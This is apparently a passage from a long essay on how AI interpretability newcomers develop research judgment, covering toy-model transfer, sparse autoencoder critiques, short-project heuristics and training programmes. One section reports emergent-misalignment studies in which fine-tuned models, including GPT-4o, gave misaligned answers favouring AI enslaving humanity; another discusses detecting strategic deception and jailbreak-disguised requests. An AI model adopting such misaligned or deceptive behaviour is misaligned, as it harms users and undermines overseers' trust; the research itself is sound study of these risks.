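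Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the angles of the two inputs using the trigonometric identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, because a wrong answer that scores high for one value scores lower for others.

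They tested this explanation, one of the most complete explanations of a neural network so far, by removing frequencies from the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead.

Two years later, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same method in three ordinary language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025). They used the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models solved between 77% and 98% of them. All three models represented a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit.

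To check that GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, used the helix, they gave it a sum with one number changed and inserted their reconstruction of the original number into its activations. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. Inserting the model's own activations for that number raised it by 8.3 points, and inserting a reconstruction based on a polynomial curve raised it by 3.1. They also found that layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

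So the circles carried over, and so did the idea that a model adds by rotating around them. Kantamneni and Tegmark took that hypothesis from the tiny network, which must have saved them a lot of searching. Much else was different or remained unclear:

- They couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the same identities.
- On three of five other tasks, including division, a generic summary of the activations worked better than the helix.
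- The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.
- Models that read numbers one digit at a time must need extra steps.
- Another group argues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no single algorithm.

The technique didn't transfer cleanly even to the next toy problem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other operations, had warned that Fourier transforms, the tool that reveals the frequencies, were specific to modular addition. Researchers nevertheless used the same transform on networks trained to multiply, saw many frequencies, and concluded that multiplication uses a different method that is harder to read. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the extra frequencies appeared because the transform didn't suit the network's method, which is to multiply by adding exponents. On a clock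 with 7 hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to exponents, the frequencies are as sparse as they were for addition.

A researcher could have learned from the first project either to apply a Fourier transform or to look for coordinates in which the operation becomes a rotation. She would have got stuck here with the first lesson, but perhaps not with the second. Both lessons fit the original result equally well, so she would have needed a second, different problem to tell them apart.

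Nanda had good reason to be pleased with this result, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thank him for suggestions. Yet seven months after their paper, he advised leaving such toy problems alone. By then he had also largely given up hope of reverse-engineering a whole model. He now thinks models have some understandable structure that drives important behaviour, plus a very long tail of niche heuristics. Ordinary addition is also about the closest task to modular addition that a language model does. I think the result shows near transfer, and it is weak evidence about whether the same methods would reveal how a model deceives someone.

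### The slow verdict on sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder also grew out of toy models. In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions. When the features were rare enough, a network could fit five of them into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon, though the features then interfered with each other somewhat. If language models do the same, a tool that separates the overlapping features might make the models readable.

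A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the list. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once.

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that sparse autoencoders had found many interpretable features in a one-layer language model, and much more work on the method followed. At one point, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science.

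Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) got fast feedback from reconstruction scores, which Google DeepMind later found hard to interpret, and from reading examples of what each feature responded to. But nobody had a list of a language model's true features to check their results against. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels noted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had been a hot topic in the field for a year and a half, yet there had been relatively few rigorous comparisons with simpler methods.

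In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team published such a comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They trained classifiers to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, including when a jailbreak disguised the request. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for testing. The test prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks missing from the training set. One classifier was an ordinary linear probe that used all of a model's activations. The others could use only one to fifty sparse autoencoder features.

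The team mispredicted the results on unfamiliar data because they thought classifiers with few features would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. With five or more features, these classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, while the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both. The autoencoder did help the team quickly find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they then removed.

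This result was only one of the team's reasons for changing course. Other groups had found similar problems, and the tool had known flaws, such as missing features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe these results as substantially more negative than those in the preliminary version they had published a few months earlier.

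DeepMind's announcement came 17 months after the October 2023 results, the first on a language model. In September 2025, 23 months after those results, Nanda told newcomers that incremental work on sparse autoencoders was a fad nearing its end. Measured from the toy models, the intervals are 30 and 36 months. Nanda included some of his own papers in the criticism. He thought the work had made some sense while the tool might still transform the field and each new paper taught people something, and he expected some people to disagree that it was a fad.

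The delay came mostly from measuring reconstruction instead, and had little to do with slow experiments. A linear probe takes an afternoon. The comparison also needed good autoencoders for a fairly capable model, but the team could have run it soon after those were ready. Dozens more reconstruction experiments would have had the same bias (the b of the earlier formula), however quickly anyone ran them.

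Basic checks on the measures themselves came even later. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, these scored about as well on standard measures as autoencoders trained on real language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of the features. The newcomer with the taboo models ran a control like the random-weights one on her third day. People who would run that control unprompted on a single plot may not think to run it on a measure the whole field uses, though the need for it is much easier to see afterwards.

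### Who still values them

Sam Marks, whose team ran the hidden-goal auditing game, thinks DeepMind's test is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than it seems. He argues that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations might not produce classifiers that generalise better. He thinks the experiment tested the idea that a classifier should rely on a few readable concepts, which could be false however good sparse autoencoders are.

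Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where researchers lack the data to separate a good mechanism from a bad one. His team worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They read through the autoencoder features it used and switched off the ones related to gender, without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident in the method on harder cases, though he still finds the basic argument sound.

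Marks also grants that people who wanted a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts should change their minds a lot. He had less to revise because he had been treating the tool as a fancy form of clustering. DeepMind's team and Nanda both still recommend it for exploring odd behaviour when a researcher doesn't know what to look for. The slow correction was therefore mostly to the most ambitious hopes for the tool. A newcomer who joined in 2024 could have learned a tool she would still use but expected too much from it.

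### A safety problem that fits on a laptop

Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, after training the model on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humanity. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

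Before publication, the team asked other researchers to predict results like these. The researchers did badly and found the results very surprising. This kind of direct test of experts' intuitions about a safety question is rare.

The effect was hard to study at first. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, and an open model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Nanda, published better model organisms. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time. A model with only half a billion parameters also showed the effect, giving misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

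A model that small runs on a laptop, so a newcomer can now change the training data in the morning and see the effect by the afternoon. Turner and colleagues used their models to study why the bad behaviour spreads. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one area, but that this narrow solution is less efficient and less stable than general misalignment.

The teams used different training data, so the percentages don't show a trend with model size. The effect isn't limited to small models, though, because Betley and colleagues first found it in a large one. OpenAI researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to trace the effect in GPT-4o to features associated with film villains and similar characters. The tool's remaining supporters have this kind of exploratory work in mind.

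The small models still leave out what makes the problem hard. They give alarming answers to open-ended questions, so a researcher can count those answers, but she can't learn from them whether a more capable model would become misaligned in the same way and hide it.

### A field's record and one person's

Techniques carried over best from small problems to hard ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark got a good hypothesis about language models from circles and rotations, researchers scaled autoencoders from one-layer models to large ones, and they could produce emergent misalignment in models of very different sizes. But the multiplication networks show that researchers can also apply a technique to a problem it doesn't fit and still get something that looks like a result.

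Scepticism carried over less reliably from small problems to hard ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with several alternatives and reported the tasks on which an alternative did better. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders ran careful experiments for a long time before many of them questioned the metrics they were improving.

I can't find a clear case where success on a small problem taught anyone which research direction to choose. The modular addition result recurred in language models, but Nanda dropped the direction anyway. Toy models of superposition encouraged a large research effort that many of the people involved now think was too large. Researchers became interested in emergent misalignment because of a surprising result in a large model, and small models came afterwards. That order seems safer because nobody had to guess whether the effect would hold at a larger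 scale.

All of this is indirect evidence about how one person's judgment develops. A field's choices can improve because some people leave and others arrive, even if nobody's judgment gets better. A field can also change course more slowly than its members, some of whom may have doubted sparse autoencoders in 2023. The three histories aren't independent either. Nanda co-wrote central papers in all of them, and Kantamneni led both the work on addition and one of the studies that reported negative results on sparse autoencoders.

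Their careers come closer to the evidence a newcomer would want. Less than three years after a celebrated result on a toy problem, Nanda was advising people against such problems, and he changed his mind only after seeing results on real models. But he already had a research group, strong colleagues and regular access to other people's findings. A better test would be to have newcomers predict, before anyone checks, which findings from small models will hold up in larger ones. If those who had spent six months on toy problems predicted no better than those who had just started, that would be fairly direct evidence that the practice hadn't carried over.

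## When to drop a project and when to stay with it

Nanda wants newcomers to change projects after each sprint unless the work looks very promising, because beginners' ideas often fail and beginners get attached to them anyway. If they had to justify leaving, they might spend months on a failing project. The critics worry instead that newcomers will leave hard problems because they made no progress in the first two weeks. No default prevents both mistakes, so a lot depends on how well newcomers can judge a project after two weeks.

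### Failing sooner

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gives a good argument for testing projects early in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan and most of his work. He made little progress for over a year. After he changed his approach, he finished a project about every four months, though he says other changes helped too.

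Suppose a project has two parts that both have to work. One is a tricky calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, because the researcher has done many like it. The other takes 2 hours, but she has never tried anything similar and gives it a 65% chance. If she starts with the calculation, she will spend 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average before she finishes or gives up. If she starts with the unfamiliar part, she will spend 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours. Her chance of finishing is about 59% either way. Starting with the unfamiliar part saves her four hours on average because she finds out sooner if the project is going to fail.

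Steinhardt suggests ranking the parts by −ln(p)/t, where p is a part's chance of success and t is the time it takes. This is the rate at which failures turn up, assuming they are equally likely to appear at any moment. The rate is about 0.009 per hour for the calculation and 0.215 for the unfamiliar part. The hardest part doesn't always come first. A part with a 10% chance of success that takes a month of full-time work has a rate of about 0.014, so she should do it after a one-hour check that she expects to pass 95% of the time.

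A researcher can often test part of a project without completing it. Before preparing a large dataset, she can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If one component is difficult to build, she can give the system the right answers for that component and see whether the rest works with them.

So far this supports looking hard at a project in its first two weeks. But Steinhardt thinks a researcher needs a solid argument that an idea can't work before she abandons it. If she tries an approach once and fails, she may have tried only 0.1% of the ways of carrying it out. He doesn't think she has ruled it out just because it seems unlikely to work or because she feels less motivated after a few attempts. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising they were all failing for the same reason, though he could have seen this from his data after a couple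 of weeks.

A researcher following Steinhardt would therefore leave a project quickly after finding a fatal flaw, but might stay with an idea that had shown neither a flaw nor a result. Nanda's default is to drop such an idea. That default further assumes that good ideas usually look promising within a sprint.

### What two weeks can tell her

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one in five of a researcher's ideas is good, and that a bad idea has a 20% chance of looking promising after two weeks. She continues only with the promising ideas, and fully testing each one takes 20 weeks, including the first two. Her results from 100 ideas then depend on how often the good ones look promising at two weeks.

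| | Good ideas show promise with probability 0.8 | Good ideas show promise with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas kept, out of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Bad ideas kept, out of 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of kept ideas that are good | 50% | 27% |
| Share of dropped ideas that are good | 6% | 18% |
| Weeks of work per good idea found | 49 | 99 |

If she gave every idea the full 20 weeks, she would spend 100 weeks for each good one. With fast ideas, changing by default halves that time, and she loses only a fifth of the good ones. With slow ideas, it saves her almost no time, and she drops 14 of the 20 good ones. Of the slow ideas she drops, 18% are good, barely below the 20% she started with.

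The early result also affects what she learns. A disappointing fortnight should cut her odds that a fast idea is good to a quarter of what they were, but her odds for a slow idea only to seven eighths. If she reacts equally strongly to both, she is mostly training her intuition on noise. She can't correct the mistake later, because she never finds out how the dropped ideas would have turned out.

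Most researchers have a mixture of fast and slow ideas. If ten of a researcher's 20 good ideas are fast and ten are slow, she keeps eight fast ones and three slow ones, so nearly three quarters of the good ideas she keeps are fast. In Wentworth's story, funding kept Bob on the easy problem, but here the researcher does the sorting herself. After a year, she might reasonably conclude that ideas with quick results are the ones that work.

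She can do better by working on each idea longer before deciding whether to drop it. Suppose that after eight weeks the slow ideas show promise with probability 0.8, and bad ideas still do with probability 0.2. If she decides then, she spends about 74 weeks per good idea, compared with 99 if she decides after two weeks. Two weeks is the right limit only if good and bad ideas look different by then. For the hard questions, nobody knows how long it takes to tell them apart, and for some it may be impossible by working on current systems.

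### Scientists with room to fail

Funders of science also have to decide how soon to judge people. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two approaches to funding the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funded scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. The standard NIH grant typically lasted about three years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure.

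HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but worked on NIH terms. They gave more weight to the award winners whose records made them look like people HHMI would choose. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the HHMI scientists' appointments.

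The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least cited work from before the appointment. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well, those scientists should have had fewer flops. The increase in both successes and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks. They also moved into newer topics.

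The weighting can only adjust for what was in people's records, and HHMI's reviewers may have seen promise that wasn't in them. The scientists also got money, prestige, freedom and time together, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from HHMI's patience.

The scientists in both groups had impressive records and ran their own laboratories. Giving such people more time is less risky than giving it to a beginner, who may have fewer good ideas and may not notice when she is stuck. The timescales also differ greatly, since even a three-year grant is as long as 78 two-week sprints. So the result gives little reason to think that beginners should stay on their first projects for longer.

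The comparison between NIH and HHMI scientists is more informative about the consequences of failure. An NIH scientist whose project fails may lose the money that pays for the laboratory. A newcomer who drops a throwaway project on Friday loses a week, so in this respect her situation is closer to an HHMI scientist's. But if she needs a paper by a certain date to get a job or a grant, she has a strong reason to drop whatever isn't working yet, even if she thinks it is her best idea.

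### Exploring, then concentrating

It may be necessary to try many things first and then stay with one. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at this in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, which covers 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which a person produces a cluster of unusually successful work, and the study measured success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations.

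The study grouped each scientist's papers into topics based on shared citations. It then measured how widely each scientist's work was spread across topics using −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n, where pᵢ is the share of the n papers on topic i. The score is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different one. Eight papers split evenly between two topics score 0.33. John Fenn's papers scored 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the work that won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

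Liu and colleagues compared real careers with versions in which the hot streak started at a random point. When a scientist went from working more widely than usual to working more narrowly than usual, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin, so a 10% chance would become about 12%. The increase was 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. A hot streak was less likely than the baseline to begin when someone explored without narrowing afterwards or narrowed without exploring first.

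They call the effect modest and the evidence correlational. Success might well cause some of the concentration, since a scientist who has just found something important has good reason to keep working on it. They also included only people with long careers, which excludes anyone who explored for three years, found nothing and left science.

They also found that the topic scientists later concentrated on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular one they had explored. The scientists seem to have looked back over several possibilities and picked one. A newcomer who reviews only her current project every two weeks never makes that comparison. Before committing to a long project, she could go back over everything she has tried, including the projects she dropped.

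People had published papers on these topics, so exploring one probably took months rather than days. Nanda's schedule follows a similar order, but a beginner's month of throwaway projects may be too short and shallow to count as the same kind of exploration. Liu and colleagues also didn't study beginners.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant to beginners, and its results are less encouraging for people who switch a lot. The study followed 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals, and measured how often two consecutive papers were on different topics. The most productive tenth switched less than the others in the first 12 years of their careers, but more later on. Physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage.

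The two findings can both be true, because Zeng and colleagues counted every switch, while Liu and colleagues looked at the change from a broad period to a narrow one. A physicist who alternates between two topics switches constantly without concentrating on either. It is also unclear whether switching did any harm, because a young physicist who joins a strong group with a productive topic has good reason to stay and would probably have published a lot anyway. Both teams could see only published papers, so a two-week project that someone dropped without publishing would not count as a switch.

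Changing discipline is a much bigger move than changing projects, but the evidence on it does concern people at the start of a research career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 PhD applications to one American university. Among applicants who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized change of field were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than similar students who hadn't changed field, probably because they had more to learn first. Students who moved further published and were cited about as much as the rest, and were no more likely to have outstanding early results. A newcomer who moves between two interpretability projects keeps most of her code and knowledge, so the move should slow her down far less, but it will slow her down more if each new project needs different tools.

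Evidence about individual projects comes from structural biology, where laboratories try to work out the shapes of proteins and decide each day which ones to try again. *Exploit or Explore?* reports that, in simulations where the laboratories did no exploring, they would have produced substantially less, with substantially fewer citations. This supports trying many projects when researchers can tell whether an attempt worked, as these laboratories could. Someone working on a hard alignment question may not know when she has an answer.

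### Stopping without early results

A researcher whose question takes a long time to answer still needs a way to decide when to stop. She can decide in advance what would make her give up, and choose signs she can see before she has a result.

Suppose a newcomer wants to label examples of strategic deception without relying on a model's written reasoning. She doesn't expect to find a method within two weeks, so she gives herself eight. Before starting, she writes down that the main obstacle is finding out what the model believes. She will stop early if she can explain why every approach she can think of runs into that obstacle, or if she has nothing new to tell an experienced colleague about it at two fortnightly reviews in a row.

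In the first two weeks, she asks the model the same questions in many different settings. Its answers vary, and she can't tell whether its beliefs changed or only its honesty. By default she would now change projects, but she has learned why the approach failed, so she stays and spends the next two weeks training a probe to detect beliefs. To train it, she needs examples where she already knows what the model believes, which is what she couldn't determine in the first two weeks. Because she notices this after four weeks, she doesn't try a third approach that needs the same information.

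She now looks for a case where she can establish the belief another way. A colleague trains a false fact into a model, and she checks whether the model relies on that fact in tasks that never mention it directly. After eight weeks she still can't label strategic deception in general, but she can test the smaller question of whether planted beliefs behave like beliefs a model picked up in ordinary training. She and her colleague can decide whether to spend another eight weeks on it.

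At each review she judged the question by what she had learned about the obstacle, and she dropped individual approaches as soon as she understood why they failed. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also let someone change approach after two weeks while keeping the same problem. But beginners often struggle to tell why something failed and may mistake a bug for a deep obstacle, so Nanda's default is probably safer for their first few projects.

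A researcher can also keep explaining failures and never stop the project. Garriga-Alonso had technical successes for years in a field he later considered hopeless, and he could have reported something new at every review. So she also needs the eight-week limit, and someone else should decide whether to extend it. The colleague can be wrong too, as Szegedy's mentors were about his best ideas. And someone in the long, vague confusion that aysja describes might have nothing to report for months and still be doing good work.

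A newcomer can lower the stakes by working on one slow question alongside her sprints, perhaps one day a week. She then doesn't have to choose between dropping it after two weeks and committing half a year to it, though at that pace eight weeks of work will take her most of a year. She should also keep usable notes on the ideas she drops, including why she dropped each one. An idea she dropped only because two weeks had passed without a result may be nearly as promising as when she started.

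## What training programmes show about short projects

Nanda uses short projects to choose and train the people he supervises in MATS. Apart Research, which organises weekend research competitions, and ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, also run short projects. All three report what their participants did afterwards, so they are the closest thing so far to a trial of the advice to do many short projects.

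### From twelve hours to twelve weeks

To apply to Nanda's stream, a newcomer picks an interpretability problem, works on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sends him a write-up. Nanda wants to learn something new from the write-up and looks for good taste, among other things. He says his assessments are very noisy and that he designed the task to be useful even to people he turns down.

For the round that began in September 2025, Nanda planned to take about 32 applicants into a paid five-week online phase. They would spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and joint projects lasting several days, then pair up for a two-week, full-time sprint. Nanda would pick about eight people, largely based on their sprints, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers in pairs. Many would stay another 3 to 12 months to finish a paper or start a second. The next round, advertised in DMANET's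 *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), kept the five-week phase and the 32 places.

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He says almost all his recent scholars have published at least one conference paper as joint first author. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in an earlier round, is now the institute's Head of Model Transparency, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

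People who leave after five weeks also seem to benefit. The median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In one round, five of those who left found other mentors in MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. If about 24 people left at that stage, as in later rounds, at least a third of them turned a two-week sprint into a paper.

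These are good results, but the programme includes rather few short projects. Someone who reaches Berkeley has done perhaps four or five: the application, two or three projects of several days, and one sprint. Nanda's written schedule would include at least 13 in six months. The scholars write their papers during a later, long project, so the stream mostly tests whether a handful of short projects is good preparation for a long one.

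The sprint is also an entrance exam. With two weeks to win one of eight places, a newcomer has good reason to pick a problem that will produce a result by the deadline. Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful, though he says participants are generally cooperative.

### A weekend at Apart

Apart's sprints last about 48 hours, and teams submit a short research report at the end. By November 2025, Apart had run 45 sprints, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. The best teams can move on to its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal, and then to a fellowship of four to six months.

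Few sprint participants continue into Apart's Studio. Apart had supported 45 of them there since opening it in December 2024, under 1% of everyone who had ever taken part in a sprint. Many of those 5,000 people took part before the Studio existed, so the share is higher among those who could have joined, but even if only half could have, it would be under 2%. Apart also counts 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 people placed in jobs. If each publication grew out of a different sprint report, about one report in 22 led to a publication. Teams may also continue without Apart's help, and Apart admits that it has tracked participants at local sites poorly.

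Many participants don't finish a report. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 sprint with more than 500 participants and 70 projects. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, written by the organiser of that Colombian site, reports that 33 people turned up on the Friday and 25 of them submitted a total of 11 reports. Most had never done AI safety research before. If teams in the January sprint were the same size as Bogota's, about 160 people submitted something, or roughly a third of participants.

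Apart gives teams quick feedback on their choice of problem. For a sprint in April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned to have more than 40 judges score the projects on novelty and impact as well as rigour and clarity. This is similar to Olah's suggestion of asking a mentor to score ideas, and it has the same weakness.

The Bogotá organiser thinks the impact of a weekend comes mostly from what happens afterwards, and that one volunteer's spare time limited the follow-up there. The research group EleutherAI had more success keeping people involved in its summer programme, which had 12 projects. Of the 142 people it accepted, 99 were still active at the end, and some carried on for months. Established researchers had proposed the projects, which may have helped because each project already had someone committed to it.

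### The last week of ARENA

ARENA's participants spend most of the course on set exercises, then do a project of their own in the final five days, alongside careers talks and advice. The course that ended in June 2026 drew 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. Several of them wanted more time for the project, as did some people on the previous course.

Neither of ARENA's 2026 reports gives the number of final projects that anyone continued. In the reports' survey answers, 8 of 28 people in ARENA 5.0 chose the final week as their favourite part of the course, as did 5 of 27 in ARENA 6.0, 4 of 29 in ARENA 7.0 and 3 of 26 in ARENA 8.0. The decline could mean the rest of the course got better, and enjoyment is a poor guide to learning.

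Participants' ratings of their own skills are a little more informative. In June 2026, their average confidence in reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10, while their confidence in building one standard kind of agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. Their confidence rose most for the specific task they had practised, which fits the research on transfer. They also wanted more guidance on what separates a strong test of a language model from a weak one, and said the week on these tests gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Writing a good test takes more judgment than building a standard agent and is harder to mark.

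Two remarks from ARENA 5.0 bear more directly on taste. One participant reported having "a bit more research taste", then praised the chance to discuss opinions about different research paths. Another said "I used to overthink theory of change" and now felt able to take up some projects. (A theory of change is an account of how work would lead to the result one cares about.) That change probably helps someone who never starts anything for fear of picking the wrong problem. But a critic could cite the same remark as evidence that short projects teach people to stop asking why their work matters, and the survey doesn't show which reading is right.

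### What hiring teams ask for

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS used 31 interviews with research leaders, funders and others to sort researchers into three types. Iterators improve ideas by running experiments, connectors create new research directions, and amplifiers help others produce more, such as by managing them. Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted iterators more than amplifiers, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more. For independent research, iterators ranked above connectors.

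Iterators rely mainly on tactical judgment, and connectors rely mainly on strategic judgment. According to a summary posted under *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, connectors need long periods of study, debate and immersion, while iterators are easier to develop through technical experience and training on the job. Short projects therefore suit iterators, the type most employers were looking for in 2024.

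The demand for iterators may not last. When MATS held 23 more interviews at the end of 2025, technical teams still strongly preferred iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the daily running of experiments. MATS now describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill, and one that is hard to teach. It presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked, though the three types still seemed sound.

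Some of the organisations also said that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so that they could screen four or five times as many people, even though less research would get done. I think both can be right. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone works well in a particular team, even if three months isn't enough to see whether she can set her own direction. But if an experienced supervisor can't judge a researcher's independence after three months, the researcher is unlikely to learn much about it herself from a two-week sprint.

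Hiring teams can say what they need for their current research, but their answers don't show whether it is the right research to do. Wentworth doubts that it is when he criticises the field's recruitment.

### Who gets in, and who helps

Strong results after a selective programme are partly due to selection. Suppose sprint scores correlate at 0.5 with lasting research skill, and Nanda takes the top eight scorers out of 32. On average, those eight would already be about 0.8 standard deviations more skilled than the 24 he turned down, and they would do better research even if they learned nothing in Berkeley.

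Jobs are an even weaker measure. Six people who completed ARENA in June 2026 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had accepted or secured their offers before the course began. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But people apply to MATS because they want to work in those fields, and the 75% isn't compared with the rate among similar applicants who didn't get in.

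The programmes also combine short projects with a lot of help. Each pair in Nanda's research phase meets with him for an hour and a half every week, or 18 hours over the 12 weeks. He says his main role is to "lend you my research taste" while helping scholars develop their own. MATS adds research managers, who help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. A good paper from such a pair is evidence that newcomers can do good work when they can rely on a mentor's judgment, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would choose alone. The employers MATS interviewed seem to know this, since they trust a recommendation from someone who has worked closely with a candidate more than they trust the candidate's publications.

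A conference paper doesn't prove that the problem was worth choosing. Nanda's list of his scholars' highlights includes a paper that used sparse autoencoders to study hallucinations, which a leading conference selected for a talk, and others on flaws in sparse autoencoders and how to fix them. Some of that work may last. But the reviewers who accepted the hallucination paper didn't have to decide how much effort the field should put into sparse autoencoders, a question on which many researchers, including Nanda, later changed their minds.

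### Practice that nobody continues

A defender of short projects could object that follow-on shares and papers are the wrong things to count, because a newcomer's first projects are practice. If she spends a weekend on a badly chosen question and learns to check her inputs, the weekend was worthwhile even if nobody reads the report. Nanda tells even the applicants to his stream that publishing is a bonus. Apart deliberately built a process that admits many people and advances few, and says those who leave early still gain research experience.

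This seems right but incomplete, and it means that Apart's low follow-on share isn't evidence against weekend sprints as training. By the same reasoning, papers from the few participants who continue can't show that the practice worked. Programmes would have to measure participants' decisions instead, for example by asking them before and after the training to pick the better of two experiments whose results the organisers already know. ARENA's surveys come closest to this, but they record how confident participants feel.

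None of these programmes' documents compares newcomers who did several short projects with similar newcomers who did one long one. The three weeks before the sprint in Nanda's stream would be a convenient time to make this comparison. He could randomly assign half the group to do several short projects and the other half to do a single three-week project, then ask people who don't know who was in which half to grade everyone's sprint. He would have to pair people within their own half, so that each sprint grade reflects only one kind of preparation.

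One round would probably be too small. Even if each person were graded separately, with 16 in each half he would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which would be a huge effect for three weeks of training. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each half, or four rounds. Even four rounds would show little about strategic judgment, because a two-week sprint mostly rewards tactical judgment.
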